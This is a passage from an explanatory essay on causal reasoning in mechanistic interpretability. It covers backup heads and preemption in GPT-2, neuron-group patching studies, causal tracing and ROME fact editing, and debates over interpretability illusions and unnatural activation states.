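In the story, Billy's rock never touches the bottle. A backup in a network would be held back in the same strict sense if it contributed nothing while the main component was working. Gong and colleagues write down such a case for a mathematical proof. Let $q$ be 1 when the main heads are present and 0 when they are not, let $b$ be the backup's activation, and let $w$ be the change in the logits that favours the right answer. Then

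$$z = z_{\text{base}} + \left[q + (1-q)\,b\right]w.$$

When $q = 1$, the backup's term is multiplied by zero. Removing the backup therefore changes nothing, and no measurement of its effect in the intact model can distinguish it from an irrelevant head. If $q$ drops to 0 and $b = 1$, the backup exactly replaces the lost contribution.

GPT-2's backups don't fit this equation. In the intact model they already write +0.57 towards the right answer, and removing them lowers the model's preference for that answer by 0.30 or 0.74, depending on the method. If the name-movers preempted them completely, all of these numbers would be zero. When witnesses are held fixed, the backups' effect is 0.60, whereas Billy's is zero whatever is held fixed. The backups write 1.68 after the name-movers are removed, and about a third of that (0.57) was already present beforehand.

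The model's structure also indicates that some of the backups were not being held back by the name-movers. The eight backups are in layers 9 to 11, and the name-movers are in layers 9 and 10. Heads in the same layer run in parallel, so a backup in layer 9 receives nothing from the name-movers, and removing them leaves its output unchanged. Such a head may still matter more after the removal because later components respond differently.

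The eight backup heads also differ from one another. Wang and colleagues found that in the intact model, four closely resemble name-movers, two copy both names equally, one favours the first "John", and one seems to copy the subjects of clauses, which in these sentences is the wrong answer. Head 10.6 comes closest to a pure backup. In the intact model it already attends strongly to "Mary" but contributes only 0.07, which rises to 0.21 when the name-movers are removed.

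The story fits GPT-2 better if Billy's rock also hits the bottle, lightly, and would hit it harder if Suzy didn't throw. Both throws then contribute to the break, Suzy's much more, and her throw preempts only the extra force Billy's would otherwise have had. Similarly, the name-movers are the main cause of "Mary" and the backups are a lesser cause on the same runs. But these results are averages over many sentences. On some sentences the backups may add nothing, so that preemption is complete, and on others they may contribute most of the effect. McGrath and colleagues suggest that the theory of actual causes may help to decide which components are responsible in such cases. The theory would have to be applied to each run separately.

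Some behaviours show no sign of a second mechanism that can take over. In *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models*, Punzo, Cinà and Pezzelle (2026) studied how models choose between living and non-living continuations. For example, "The victim was examined by the" should be followed by a person, and "The victim was blinded by the" by a thing or event. They searched for circuits in GPT-2 small and in three newer models with 3 to 4 billion parameters, adding connections between components until the circuit restored 85% of the preference. This took 1.74% of the connections in Qwen 3 4B and between 7% and 13% in the other models.

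These circuits rely mostly on MLPs spread over many layers and only a little on attention heads. Punzo and colleagues report that the circuits are both necessary and sufficient for the behaviour. If a circuit had a complete backup outside it, it would not be necessary, and GPT-2's backups come close to making its name-movers unnecessary in this way. The comparison is rough, because a circuit that includes a tenth of a model's connections may also include any backups, so removing the circuit would remove them too.

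## The Lion King riddle: how many neurons in a group matter

GPT-2 small has 144 attention heads but 36,864 neurons, so claims about neurons usually concern groups. In October 2026, Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that most neurons in current language models have one main job that a person can name, and that researchers should study them directly. One of the essay's demonstrations uses a two-step riddle about the Pride Lands, the setting of *The Lion King*. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (Yavuz, 2026) recounts the demonstration. The model Qwen3-32B answers the riddle with "Scar", the villain. Goodfire picked out 18 neurons related to the film from a graph of estimated influences between the model's components. When those neurons are removed, the model answers "Simba", the hero, and the probability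 of "Scar" is 0.24. When 18 random neurons from the same layers are removed instead, the probability of "Scar" is 0.91.

The random control rules out the possibility that removing any 18 neurons from those layers would have changed the answer. It doesn't show how many of the 18 mattered, or whether removing a different group would have had the same effect. Yavuz studied these questions in smaller models, with groups of 12 neurons. A group of 12 has $2^{12} = 4{,}096$ subsets, counting the empty one, which is few enough to test them all.

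### Zeros, averages and values from other questions

In the first of two studies, Yavuz gave Qwen3-0.6B ten questions about capital cities, each with two options, such as "A. Paris / B. Stockholm", and measured the logit difference between the right letter and the wrong one. Yavuz chose the 12 neurons that looked most important when set to zero, then tried other replacement values at the last token of the prompt.

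| Replacement for the 12 activations | Change in logit difference |
|---|---|
| Zero | −27% |
| Average over other capital questions | 0% |
| Values from a question with the same right letter | 0% |
| Values from a question with the other right letter | +1% |

The model did just as well when the neurons in this group held values from a question about another country. Judged by zeroing alone, though, the group looks like a good find. Zeroing 12 random neurons did nothing. The effects of the chosen neurons added up almost perfectly, and the same neuron had the strongest effect on all ten questions, even with the options swapped. Zeroing the group also lowered the logit difference by 24% on ten new questions.

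This is because these activations hardly vary. Their typical size is 2.53, and their values on a given question typically differ by only 0.12 from their average on the others. Setting them to zero therefore removes a nearly constant contribution that the model relies on, while replacing them with values from another question barely changes them. Using these activations instead of zeros accounts for about a quarter of the logit difference, but there is no evidence that they carry information about Paris.

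Replacing an activation with its average keeps the constant part and removes the part that varies with the input. Resampling, which replaces the activation with its value on another input, also keeps the constant part but substitutes that input's information for the original. Mueller notes that researchers generally consider zero a principled replacement only if it is the unit's default value. The average can also be a poor choice. If the activations of two neurons always lie on a circle, their joint average is the centre, which no input produces.

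Resampling uses values that do occur, but its result depends on which inputs they come from. Yavuz's replacements all came from capital questions in the same format. The 12 neurons may respond to something those questions share, such as having two options. If so, values from ordinary prose might have changed the answer. Goodfire does not say in its public account what replaced the activations of the 18 neurons, so it is unclear how much of that effect came from removing a constant.

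### From "Scar" to "Simba" in smaller models

For the second study, Yavuz wrote 20 two-step questions, such as "Who killed the father of the main character of The Lion King?" The bridge is the answer to the first step, here "Simba". Three models with 1 to 1.7 billion parameters could answer nearly all the single steps but only about half of the combined questions, and when they failed, they typically gave the bridge. Yavuz kept the questions for which a model answered both steps correctly and scored the right answer at least 1 logit above the bridge.

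Yavuz patched 12 neurons, copying their activations from a run on "Who is the main character of The Lion King?" into the run on the combined question. Each question had its own group of 12, with the six neurons that had the largest measured effects and the next six by estimated effect. The answer "flips" if the bridge's logit becomes larger than the right answer's.

| | Qwen3-1.7B | Llama-3.2-1B | Gemma-3-1B |
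|---|---|---|---|
| Questions tested | 11 | 11 | 10 |
| Flips with all 12 neurons patched | 10 | 10 | 8 |
| Generated answer begins with the bridge | 9 | 9 | 8 |
| Flips with 12 random neurons patched | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Smallest subset that flips the answer: median (range) | 4 (1–6) | 2 (1–8) | 2 (1–7) |
| Smallest subset for the Lion King question | 4 | 8 | 7 |
| Questions with two disjoint subsets that each flip the answer | 3 of 10 | 7 of 10 | 7 of 8 |

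(The last three rows leave out questions whose answer the full group did not flip.)

So the flip usually didn't require the full group. The effect depended on which neurons Yavuz patched, and it grew smoothly as the number increased, with no single neuron completing a mechanism.

These neurons are more relevant to the question than the 12 in the first study. Patching them raised the bridge's logit by 4.1 and lowered the right answer's by 3.7, so it moved the model towards "Simba" as well as away from "Scar". Zeroing a group chosen for that purpose lowered the right answer's logit more (by 5.4) and raised the bridge's less (by 2.7). When asked for the country where the painter of the Mona Lisa was born, Qwen3-1.7B with its group zeroed answered "France", which is neither the right answer nor the bridge.

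A control with values from an unrelated two-step question weakens the claim that the neurons represent Simba. Those values lowered the logit difference by 85% to 92%, depending on the model, compared with 152% to 189% for the matching values. The answer flips only if the difference falls by more than 100%. Roughly half of the effect therefore comes from disturbing the neurons with the wrong values. The groups still seem tied to their own questions. When Yavuz used a group on another question, with values from that question's own first step, the logit difference fell by only 9% to 18%.

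The counts of disjoint subsets depend heavily on how close the model was to changing its answer. Of the 15 flipped questions on which the right answer had led by less than 4 logits, 13 had disjoint subsets that each flipped the answer. Of the 13 questions with a larger lead, only four did. This is expected because a small lead takes few neurons to overturn, so a group of 12 can easily contain two separate sets that are strong enough. But Yavuz chose the cut-off of 4 after looking at one model's results, and the questions with large leads also differ from the others in subject and in which model answered them.

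The study is limited in other ways. Goodfire's model is about 19 times the size of the largest model Yavuz tested, and Yavuz did not test Goodfire's neurons. Each question had only one random control group, and Yavuz intervened only at the last token. Yavuz identified the disjoint subsets from logits and did not check what text they would produce. Yavuz did check the text for four subsets for the Lion King question in Qwen3-1.7B. All four gave "Simba", but they had two neurons in common, so they were not disjoint.

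### Why two separate flipping sets are not redundant causes

If changing any one of several disjoint subsets of neurons flips the answer, the subsets are redundant as ways of changing it. But they were not redundant as causes of the original answer, because it depended on each of them.

Suppose "Scar" leads "Simba" by 3 logits, and $P$ and $Q$ are non-overlapping sets of neurons. The table shows the lead in two invented networks after patching.

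| | "Scar" needs both $P$ and $Q$ | Either $P$ or $Q$ is enough for "Scar" |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing patched | 3 | 3 |
| $P$ patched | −1 | 3 |
| $Q$ patched | −1 | 3 |
| Both patched | −5 | −5 |
| Sum of the separate effects | 4 + 4 = 8 | 0 + 0 = 0 |
| Joint effect | 8 | 8 |

In the first network, changing either set flips the answer, so both sets were necessary to keep "Scar" ahead. Yavuz's disjoint subsets fit this case. In the second network, "Scar" is overdetermined, like the output of the either-input unit.

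"Simba" has the reverse pattern in the first network. Patching both subsets puts "Simba" ahead by 5, and undoing either patch still leaves it ahead by 1, so "Simba" is overdetermined on that artificial run. The same subsets can therefore be redundant causes of "Simba" on a run the experimenter created, even though "Scar" requires both of them on the run the experimenter wanted to explain.

Overdetermination predicts small separate effects and a joint effect larger than their sum, but Yavuz found joint effects somewhat smaller than the sum. In the best-fitting rule, a subset's joint effect was about 0.8 times the sum of its members' separate effects (0.78, 0.80 and 0.83 in the three models). Only 22 of 2,112 pairs had a joint effect that clearly departed from the sum. In the first network above, a factor of 0.8 would make the joint effect 6.4 instead of 8, which is far from the pattern in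 the second network.

This is only weak evidence that overdetermination is absent from these models, because of how Yavuz chose the 12 neurons. Yavuz chose six for their large individual effects and the other six for their estimated individual effects, calculated by multiplying the planned change in an activation by the current slope of the logit difference. If two neurons overdetermined an answer, both would score low on both criteria and probably wouldn't be in the group.

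### Evidence of overdetermination

Mueller had two reasons for warning in 2024 that researchers would miss overdetermining causes. An MLP layer has thousands of neurons working in parallel, and some of them probably have similar effects on later computation. Developers can also remove many of a model's weights, or train a smaller model to copy it, without losing much performance, so the original model must contain a good deal of redundancy.

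In Mueller's example, two neurons feed a unit whose response levels off. Let the unit's output be $\sigma(x_1 + x_2 - 2)$, where $\sigma(x) = 1/(1+e^{-x})$ is the logistic function, which rises from 0 to 1 and flattens at both ends. The numbers are invented. If both inputs are 4, the output is $\sigma(6) \approx 1.00$. Removing one input lowers it to $\sigma(2) \approx 0.88$, and removing both lowers it to $\sigma(-2) \approx 0.12$. The separate effects are about 0.12 each, and the joint effect is about 0.88. A researcher who keeps only components with an effect above 0.2 would discard both inputs, although together they account for most of the output.

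But Mueller conceded in the same paper that nobody had yet demonstrated simultaneous overdetermination in a large language model. When several components have similar effects, those effects often add up, so each component makes a measurable difference and a search can find it. Yavuz's results seem to fit this pattern.

*Explicit Fuzzy Logic in the Feed-Forward Layer* (Oskin, 2026) provides some later, suggestive evidence. Oskin trained a 125-million-parameter model in which part of each MLP consists of units that compute "A and B" or "A but not B". One unit in the first layer distinguished common function words from content words. Silencing it changed the model's prediction error by less than 0.001 nats (a natural-logarithm unit). Oskin then removed the direction in the layer's output that corresponds to this distinction, which takes away every unit's contribution along that direction at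 once. This did 148 times as much damage as removing a random direction. For a unit that responded to sentence boundaries, the ratio was 228.

Oskin concludes that many units carry each feature, so no single unit is necessary. That is probably right, but it doesn't show that the effect is overdetermined. If a thousand units each supplied a thousandth of the effect, removing one would do almost nothing and removing all of them would do a lot, but the effect would not be overdetermined. Telling these cases apart requires comparing the damage from removing all the units at once with the sum of the damages from removing each one separately. Oskin instead used a random direction as the comparison.

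Oskin does make the necessary comparison for whole layers. Removing the logical units from one layer at a time caused losses that add up to about 3.5 nats, while removing them from all twelve layers at once caused a loss of 5.16. Overdetermination would make the joint loss larger than the sum, as it is here. But removing an equal number of ordinary neurons from every layer caused a loss of 4.63, so much of the damage may come from disrupting many parts of the network at once. Oskin doesn't report the losses from removing those ordinary neurons one layer at a time, so we can't tell whether their joint loss also exceeds the sum.

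Research on how models recall facts is similarly ambiguous. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, and that models recall facts through several paths. The recall is overdetermined if each path alone would have been enough, but not if each only adds a little to the correct answer's comfortable lead over the alternatives. Yavuz also cites a 2026 study by Chen and colleagues that found structurally different circuits for the same task in large language models, including a very small circuit in which no single connection is indispensable. That circuit's output could still be the sum of many small contributions.

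Even a joint effect larger than the sum of the individual effects would not distinguish overdetermination from preemption, because preemption also produces one, as with GPT-2's name-movers and backups. Holding those backups at their original activations made the name-movers' effect larger. But an overdetermining component was already contributing enough by itself, and its activation need not change, so holding it fixed makes no difference.

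A convincing demonstration would therefore need two groups of components that were both active on the original run. Removing either group alone must not change the answer, removing both must change it, and the results must stay the same when the other group is held fixed. None of the experiments above includes all of these tests.

### Searching without testing every subset

Yavuz could test every subset because the groups were so small. With $n$ neurons there are $2^n$ subsets, so each additional neuron doubles the work. At 1,000 runs a second, 12 neurons take about four seconds and 40 take about 35 years. Testing only small subsets can still take too long. At that speed, testing all of the roughly 680 million pairs of neurons in GPT-2 small would take eight days, and testing all the triples would take more than 260 years.

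One response is to make $n$ smaller first. Arora, Wu and colleagues built a method that traces circuits directly through neurons, described in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, which can supply a short list of candidates. Many such lists start from slope-based estimates like the one Yavuz used, because these score all the neurons at once. An exploratory forum post, *Do we need sparsity afterall?*, reports that an estimate of this type chose candidates well in Gemma-2-2B but overestimated the effects of large changes in activation. With overdetermination, the estimates can be too low. In the logistic example, the slope at the actual inputs is so shallow that the estimated effect of removing one input is 0.01, while the true effect is 0.12 and the joint effect is 0.88.

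Another response is to remove large groups at once. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, a companion paper to Cammarata's essay, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) zeroed the weakest 92.2% of the neuron activations they were studying in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, on every token, and the model's loss rose by only 2.9%. Unless effects cancelled out, this suggests that on a typical token no subset of those weak activations matters much while the strong ones are present. The experiment covers an enormous number of combinations at once, but it does not rule out a weak neuron and a strong one each being enough to produce the same effect.

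Far too many neurons remain to test every subset. Tigges and colleagues kept 320 in each layer, and 320 neurons have more than $10^{96}$ subsets. Larger models need more neurons. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) compares 23 models at the same 2.9% rise in loss. The largest Gemma 3 model needs about twenty times as many neurons per token as the smallest, although they make up a smaller share of its total.

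If removing a group has an effect, a researcher can divide the group in half and test removing each half. If removing one half has the whole effect, the researcher can continue by dividing that half. If removing either half alone has little effect but removing both has a large one, either half may be enough to produce the output without the other, which is the overdetermination the researcher is looking for. The initial groups have to be chosen sensibly, and Oskin's method of removing a direction is one way to collect neurons that do the same thing.

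Mueller suggests greedy search as a compromise. It removes the component with the largest effect, then also removes the one with the largest additional effect, and so on. Finding 12 neurons in GPT-2 small this way takes about 440,000 runs. The method works well for preemption, as with GPT-2's backups. It would also find the two inputs in the logistic example if it had no strict threshold. But if two components completely overdetermine an effect, removing either one alone changes nothing, so the first step gives no basis for picking either.

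Injecting activations avoids this problem. Mueller recommends that researchers also give a high activation to a component that was inactive in a run and see whether the behaviour appears. Like restoring inputs one at a time, this finds both inputs to an either-input unit. Removing and injecting every component separately takes $2n$ runs instead of $2^n$.

An injection shows that a component can produce the behaviour, but the component may have been inactive on the original run. Injecting components one at a time also misses those that work only in combination. A researcher could therefore list the components that produce the behaviour when injected and were also active on the original run, then remove them all together. If the behaviour persists when each is removed separately but stops when all are removed, the list contains redundant causes, and it may be short enough to test every subset.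 The injected values must also be ones the network could plausibly produce, because an extreme activation can change the output for reasons unrelated to the component's normal role.

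## Recalling where the Eiffel Tower is: interventions that create unnatural states

Researchers studying how models recall facts have often inserted values that the network would never produce by itself. The practice began in 2022 with a method called causal tracing.

### Causal tracing and the move to Rome

In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) investigated where GPT-2 XL, a model with 48 layers and 1.5 billion parameters, recalls facts such as the location of the Space Needle. They took 1,000 facts that the model completed correctly and ran each prompt in three ways. In the first run, they saved every activation. In the second, they added random noise to the token vectors of the subject's name, with three times the normal spread of such vectors. On average, the probability of the right answer fell from 27.0% to 8.5%. In the third, they kept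 the noise but restored one activation to its saved value, then measured how much the probability of the right answer recovered, which is a sufficiency effect.

Restoring activations in the network's late layers, at the last token of the prompt, greatly raised the probability of the correct answer. This was expected, because the model predicts the next word there. The new finding was that restoring activations in the middle layers, at the last token of the subject's name, also raised it. This second effect peaked at layer 15, where restoring one activation raised the probability by 8.7 percentage points, nearly half of the drop caused by the noise.

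Restoring the output of a single MLP or attention layer had almost no effect, so Meng and colleagues restored ten neighbouring layers at a time. At the subject's last token, restoring MLP outputs recovered up to 6.6 points, with the peak in a group centred on layer 17, while restoring attention outputs recovered only 1.6. They concluded that the middle MLPs recall facts about the subject, and tested this by changing one of those MLPs.

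Their editing method, Rank-One Model Editing (ROME), treats an MLP's second weight matrix $W$ as a memory. The neuron activations that the subject produces are a key $k_*$, and the vector that the MLP adds to the running sum is the value retrieved. An optimiser finds a value $v_*$ that makes the model give the new answer, and the edit is

$$\hat{W} = W + \Lambda\,(C^{-1}k_*)^\top, \qquad \text{with } \Lambda \text{ chosen so that } \hat{W}k_* = v_*.$$

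The matrix $C$ summarises the keys that ordinary text produces, and using it in the edit keeps the disturbance to other subjects small. In tests on 7,500 false facts, the edited model gave the new answer a higher probability than the true one on almost every original prompt and on 96.4% of rewordings. For similar subjects whose answers should not change, it gave the true answer the higher probability 75.4% of the time, compared with 78.1% before editing.

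The best-known edit makes a model place the Eiffel Tower in Rome. The edited model also placed the tower across from St Peter's Basilica. The forum post *But is it really in Rome?* recounts this example but warns that people infer too much from such edits. Meng and colleagues acknowledge that an edit works in only one direction, so changing a model's answer about the Space Needle doesn't change its answer about Seattle's iconic landmark.

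When Meng and colleagues edited facts in GPT-2 XL, the edits carried over best to reworded prompts when made at layer 18, close to where causal tracing had found the largest effect. They took this match as confirmation that they had found where the model stores facts.

### Why editing success doesn't locate a fact

That match was between averages. In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) compared the two for each of 652 facts in GPT-J, a model with 28 layers and 6 billion parameters. The tracing effect was largest in layers 1 to 3 for some facts and in layers 16 to 20 for others. If an edit works by replacing the stored fact, it should work best at the layer where tracing finds that fact.

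A larger tracing effect did not predict a more successful edit. At layer 6, the usual place to edit this model, the correlation between the two was −0.13, and at most other layers it was near zero.

| Predictor of ROME's success | Variance explained |
|---|---|
| Choice of layer | 94.7% |
| Tracing effect | 1.6% |
| Both | 94.8% |

These figures are less dramatic than they look, because at every layer tested except the last, ROME achieved over 96% of the largest possible rise in the false answer's probability. That left little variation for tracing to predict. But Hase and colleagues also tried other editing methods and other goals, including erasing a fact, where its location should matter most. Across these tests, the choice of layer explained 58.5% of the variance on average, and tracing added at most 3.2 points. Tracing helped most when the goal was to force the right answer from a noisy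 prompt, which is nearly the same as the tracing experiment.

"The model processes this fact at layer 15" and "changing the weights at layer 6 changes this fact" are different causal claims. The first means that the unaltered network's answer depends on the value layer 15 computed. The second means only that layer 6 could add some vector to the running sum that would lead later layers to "Rome". This can be true of many layers that didn't supply "Paris", because all layers add to the same sum and a strong enough contribution outweighs the others. Hase and colleagues similarly suggest that many layers could store a fact, and some happen to.

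The edit can satisfy all four of Woodward's conditions for a proper intervention on an MLP's output. But it violates M2 when used to test where the model stored "Paris", because the new vector can outweigh the stored fact without changing it. M2 forbids an intervention from affecting the model's output by a route that bypasses the supposed cause.

Tracing has its own difficulty with M2. The noise hides which landmark the prompt is about, but it also feeds the network vectors that belong to no word. Any disruption these vectors cause counts as an effect of losing the landmark. Meng and colleagues repeated the experiment with noise matched to the mean and covariance of real token vectors. The effects were smaller, but the middle MLPs still stood out. Heimersheim and Nanda recommend swapping in another landmark's name, which avoids noise.

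### A patch that combines two unrelated directions

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, showed how a patch can give exactly the expected answer by a route that the network doesn't normally use. Their smallest example is a network that copies its input $x$ to its output $y$ through three hidden units:

$$h_1 = x, \quad h_2 = 0, \quad h_3 = x, \qquad y = 0\cdot h_1 + 2\cdot h_2 + 1\cdot h_3.$$

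The first unit carries the input but is disconnected from the output. The second is dormant, meaning that it would affect the output if it changed, but it is always 0. The third copies the input to the output.

Suppose the network runs on 1, and the experimenter patches in values from a run on 5. To patch along a direction $v$ of length 1, one replaces only the part of the activation $h$ that lies along $v$ with the corresponding part of the other activation $h'$:

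$$h^{\text{patched}} = h + (v^\top h' - v^\top h)\,v.$$

Let $v$ be the sum of the first two units' directions, scaled to length 1, so $v = (1,1,0)/\sqrt{2}$. The two activations are $(1,0,1)$ and $(5,0,5)$, and their projections on $v$ are $1/\sqrt{2}$ and $5/\sqrt{2}$. Multiplying $v$ by the difference, $4/\sqrt{2}$, gives $(2,2,0)$, which adds 2 to each of the first two units.

| | $h_1$ | $h_2$ | $h_3$ | Output |
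|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input 1, nothing patched | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| $h_3$ patched | 1 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| $h_1$ patched | 5 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| $h_2$ patched | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Sum of the $h_1$ and $h_2$ directions patched | 3 | 2 | 1 | 5 |

The last patch works as well as patching the unit that does the copying. The information about the input comes from $h_1$, but the effect on the output comes from $h_2$, which the patch pushes to a value it never otherwise takes. If the claim is that the information in $h_1$ drives the output, the patch breaks M2, because it changes the output through $h_2$ alone. It also breaks M4, which requires $h_2$ to stay at 0 because it is a separate cause of the output.

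Many such combinations are possible in a transformer's MLPs. In GPT-2 small, each MLP turns 3,072 neuron activations into a vector of 768 numbers, so at least 2,304 dimensions of the neurons' activity have no effect on anything downstream. Makelov and colleagues used the task of choosing between "Mary" and "John". They searched for a direction that represents which name came first, by optimising the effect of patching it. They did this in the layer 8 MLP, which Wang and colleagues had found unimportant for this task, and in the running sum just after it. The table gives the fall in the logit difference. A fall of more than 100% means that the model on average prefers the wrong name.

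| What they patched | MLP in layer 8 | Running sum after layer 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Learned direction | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| Learned direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| Whole activation | −8% | 123.6% |

(In the running sum, "disconnected" means the part that doesn't affect the queries of the three name-mover heads.)

Removing the part of the MLP direction that cannot influence the output eliminates most of the direction's effect. Patching the whole MLP, which includes the direction, even helps the right answer slightly. The direction in the running sum passes both checks. Makelov and colleagues also replaced the MLP's weights with random numbers and still found an MLP direction with an effect above 46.7%, so such a direction need not reflect anything the MLP has learned.

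They found the same pattern for facts in GPT-2 XL. Patching a learned direction could change "Paris" to "Rome" after "The Eiffel Tower is in", but the effect disappeared when they removed the direction's disconnected part or patched the whole MLP. In layers 20 to 35, a closely related operation on a single direction reproduced ROME's edits well, but it also failed almost completely without the disconnected part. Those layers come after the peak found by tracing, so a dormant route of this kind would explain why Hase and colleagues could edit facts at layers where tracing showed little effect.

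### Is it an illusion?

Makelov and colleagues called the MLP directions an interpretability illusion. Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), a group that includes the developers of the search method, regard the same results as ordinary facts about how networks represent things. In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, they argue that the activations inputs produce will generally vary along some directions that later weights ignore, so a faithful representation may well have a disconnected part.

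Their example is $h_3$, the unit that does the copying. The part of its direction that affects the output is $(0, 0.4, 0.2)$. Patching along that part alone gives 1.8 instead of 5, only 20% of the original effect, so the right direction fails the test. Wu and colleagues get this figure by leaving the shortened direction at its reduced length. Rescaling it to length 1, as the original code does, gives hidden values of $(1, 1.6, 1.8)$ and an output of 5, the full effect, although they expect rescaling to make the loss worse. Their broader point still holds, because the misleading direction also gives 5 after rescaling, and without rescaling it keeps 40%, more than $h_3$ does. Either way, the test cannot identify the right direction in this tiny network. The test is more informative in GPT-2, where it separates the MLP from the running sum.

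Wu and colleagues also think the evidence from GPT-2 is weak. Patching the MLP direction changed the model's choice of name in only 4.2% of cases, which they interpret as a failure to find anything. Makelov and colleagues had anticipated this objection. They argued that several components usually contribute to the same signal, and that three with an effect of this size would be enough to change the answer. In their experiments on facts, they trained each direction on a single pair, such as the Eiffel Tower and the Colosseum, and tested it on the same pair. Wu and colleagues object that a direction trained this way may only return the other prompt's answer, and probably wouldn't work for new facts.

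The two groups agree more than the word "illusion" suggests. When Wu and colleagues reran the search, patching the running sum changed the answer in about 70% of cases, and patching the MLP changed it in 4%. They concluded that the MLP carries hardly any information about name order.

They still disagree about which variables an explanation may use. In the copying network, one can replace $h_1$ and $h_2$ with $p = (h_1+h_2)/\sqrt{2}$ and $q = (h_1-h_2)/\sqrt{2}$. The output is then

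$$y = \sqrt{2}\,p - \sqrt{2}\,q + h_3,$$

which on the input 1 comes to $1 - 1 + 1$. Patching $p$ from the run on 5 gives $5 - 1 + 1 = 5$. In this description $p$ is a genuine cause whose effect $q$ normally cancels, and it passes Halpern's test, because the output changes if $p$ changes while $q$ and $h_3$ keep their actual values. Nothing about the network has changed except the list of variables.

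Makelov and colleagues concede this for the toy network. They argue that in a real transformer, nearly every MLP between a component that writes a feature and one that uses it would need such a cancelling pair, even an MLP with random weights. They find it more plausible that the MLP in layer 8 plays no part. This argument is a good reason to prefer their description, but it depends on treating MLPs and heads as the natural units, which patching results can't establish.

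### How far patches leave the natural range

In *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (ICLR 2026), Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) tested whether three common interventions on Llama models produce activations unlike those the models normally have: adding the average difference in activations between two conditions, replacing an activation with a sparse autoencoder's reconstruction (an approximation built from a small number of learned features), and patching a learned subspace. They measured how far, on average, the altered activations would have to move to match the natural ones. For all three methods, this distance was larger than the distance between two sets of natural activations.

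Unnatural states are hard to avoid when patching individual coordinates. Suppose a model's natural activations for some category fill a disc of radius $r$. If we replace the first coordinate of $(0, r)$ with that of $(r, 0)$, both measured from the centre, we get $(r, r)$, which is $\sqrt{2}\,r$ from the centre, 41% further out than any natural activation. Grant and colleagues prove that the only convex shapes without this problem are boxes aligned with the coordinates. M4 doesn't prevent it, because M4 requires keeping the other coordinate at its old value, which creates the unnatural pair.

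Some of these divergences are harmless. If later weights $W$ satisfy $Wv = 0$, adding $v$ to an activation cannot affect what follows. Later layers may also respond only to whether a number is positive, in which case a patch can create a combination that never occurs naturally and still leave the behaviour unchanged. Whether a divergence is harmless also depends on the claim being made, because a change that has no effect on the final answer may still mislead someone studying an intermediate layer.

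The harmful divergences activate what Grant and colleagues call hidden pathways, which are inactive on all natural inputs of the relevant kind. In their example, three units feed a score, and a positive score means class A. Each class has two natural activations. The experimenter tries to turn each B activation into an A activation by adding the average difference between the classes.

| | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Score |
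|---|---|---|---|---|
| First natural A | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Second natural A | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Either natural B | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| First B, shifted | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Second B, shifted | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |

Both shifts produce the answer A, but the first does so only through unit 3, which no natural input activates. The first shift is a proper intervention on the list of numbers, but it violates M2 when used to test the network's representation of class A.

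The side effects may show up only in other contexts. Grant and colleagues extend the example with a third class, C, and a separate context value. Without a patch, the network answers C only if the context value exceeds 1.25. After the first shift, any value above 0.75 is enough. An experimenter who tested only low context values would see the expected A every time.

An obvious remedy is to move a patched activation back to the nearest blend of natural ones. In the example, this removes the first shift's effect, which Grant and colleagues take as confirmation that the effect came from the divergence. But the nearest blend here is the midpoint of the two natural A activations, which scores 0. The same correction would also cancel the second shift, which worked through an ordinary unit.

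Their own remedy changes how the search learns a direction or subspace. For each patch, they collect natural activations from inputs that already have the intended combination of properties, and average them to get a target $h_{\text{CL}}$. The search then pays a penalty for the patched activation $\hat{h}$ being far from the target or pointing in a different direction:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{CL}} = \tfrac{1}{2}\lVert \hat{h} - h_{\text{CL}}\rVert^2 - \tfrac{1}{2}\cos(\hat{h}, h_{\text{CL}}).$$

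On a 7-billion-parameter Llama-based model, giving this penalty a small weight reduced the divergence without making the patches less accurate. On synthetic data with ten classes, a version that used only the penalty, applied to the relevant subspaces, cut the divergence from 0.032 to 0.007. Accuracy stayed above 99% with either method. The penalty also helped learned subspaces carry over to new classes. Across 30 training runs, the ones with less divergence generally did better on unfamiliar data.

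The penalty discourages both harmless and harmful divergences, and a small divergence can still activate a hidden pathway. Its targets are averages, which may not be natural states either, like the midpoint in the example.

### Checks for a patching experiment

These studies suggest several checks, most of which take little extra work:

- Replace the subject with another real one, or repeat the experiment with more than one kind of noise.
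- Measure the distance between patched and natural activations, and compare it with the distance between two natural samples. Look for units that are active only in patched runs.
- Patch the whole component, and patch the learned direction without the part that later weights ignore. If either removes the effect, suspect a breach of M2.
- Where possible, search for directions in the running sum. Everything that earlier components contribute at that position passes through it, so none of it can bypass the patch.
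- Learn directions from many examples and test them on new ones. Then repeat the search with random weights in the component.
- Report how often the answer changes as well as the change in the logit difference, which can be large when no answer changes.
- Repeat successful patches in other contexts. Nobody can test every context, so this lowers the risk of hidden side effects without removing it.
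- Before using a successful edit as evidence of where a fact is stored, try the same edit at other layers and compare the results fact by fact.

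## Comparing two pairs: a causal variable spread over many neurons

A patching experiment is more informative when the researcher has predicted its result from an explicit algorithm. The standard example is a task from comparative psychology in which the subject sees two pairs of items and judges whether the relation within one pair, same or different, also holds within the other. The answer is "yes" for two squares followed by two circles, because the items match in both pairs. It is also "yes" for a square and a triangle followed by a circle and a star, because the items match in neither pair. It is "no" for two squares followed by a circle and a star.

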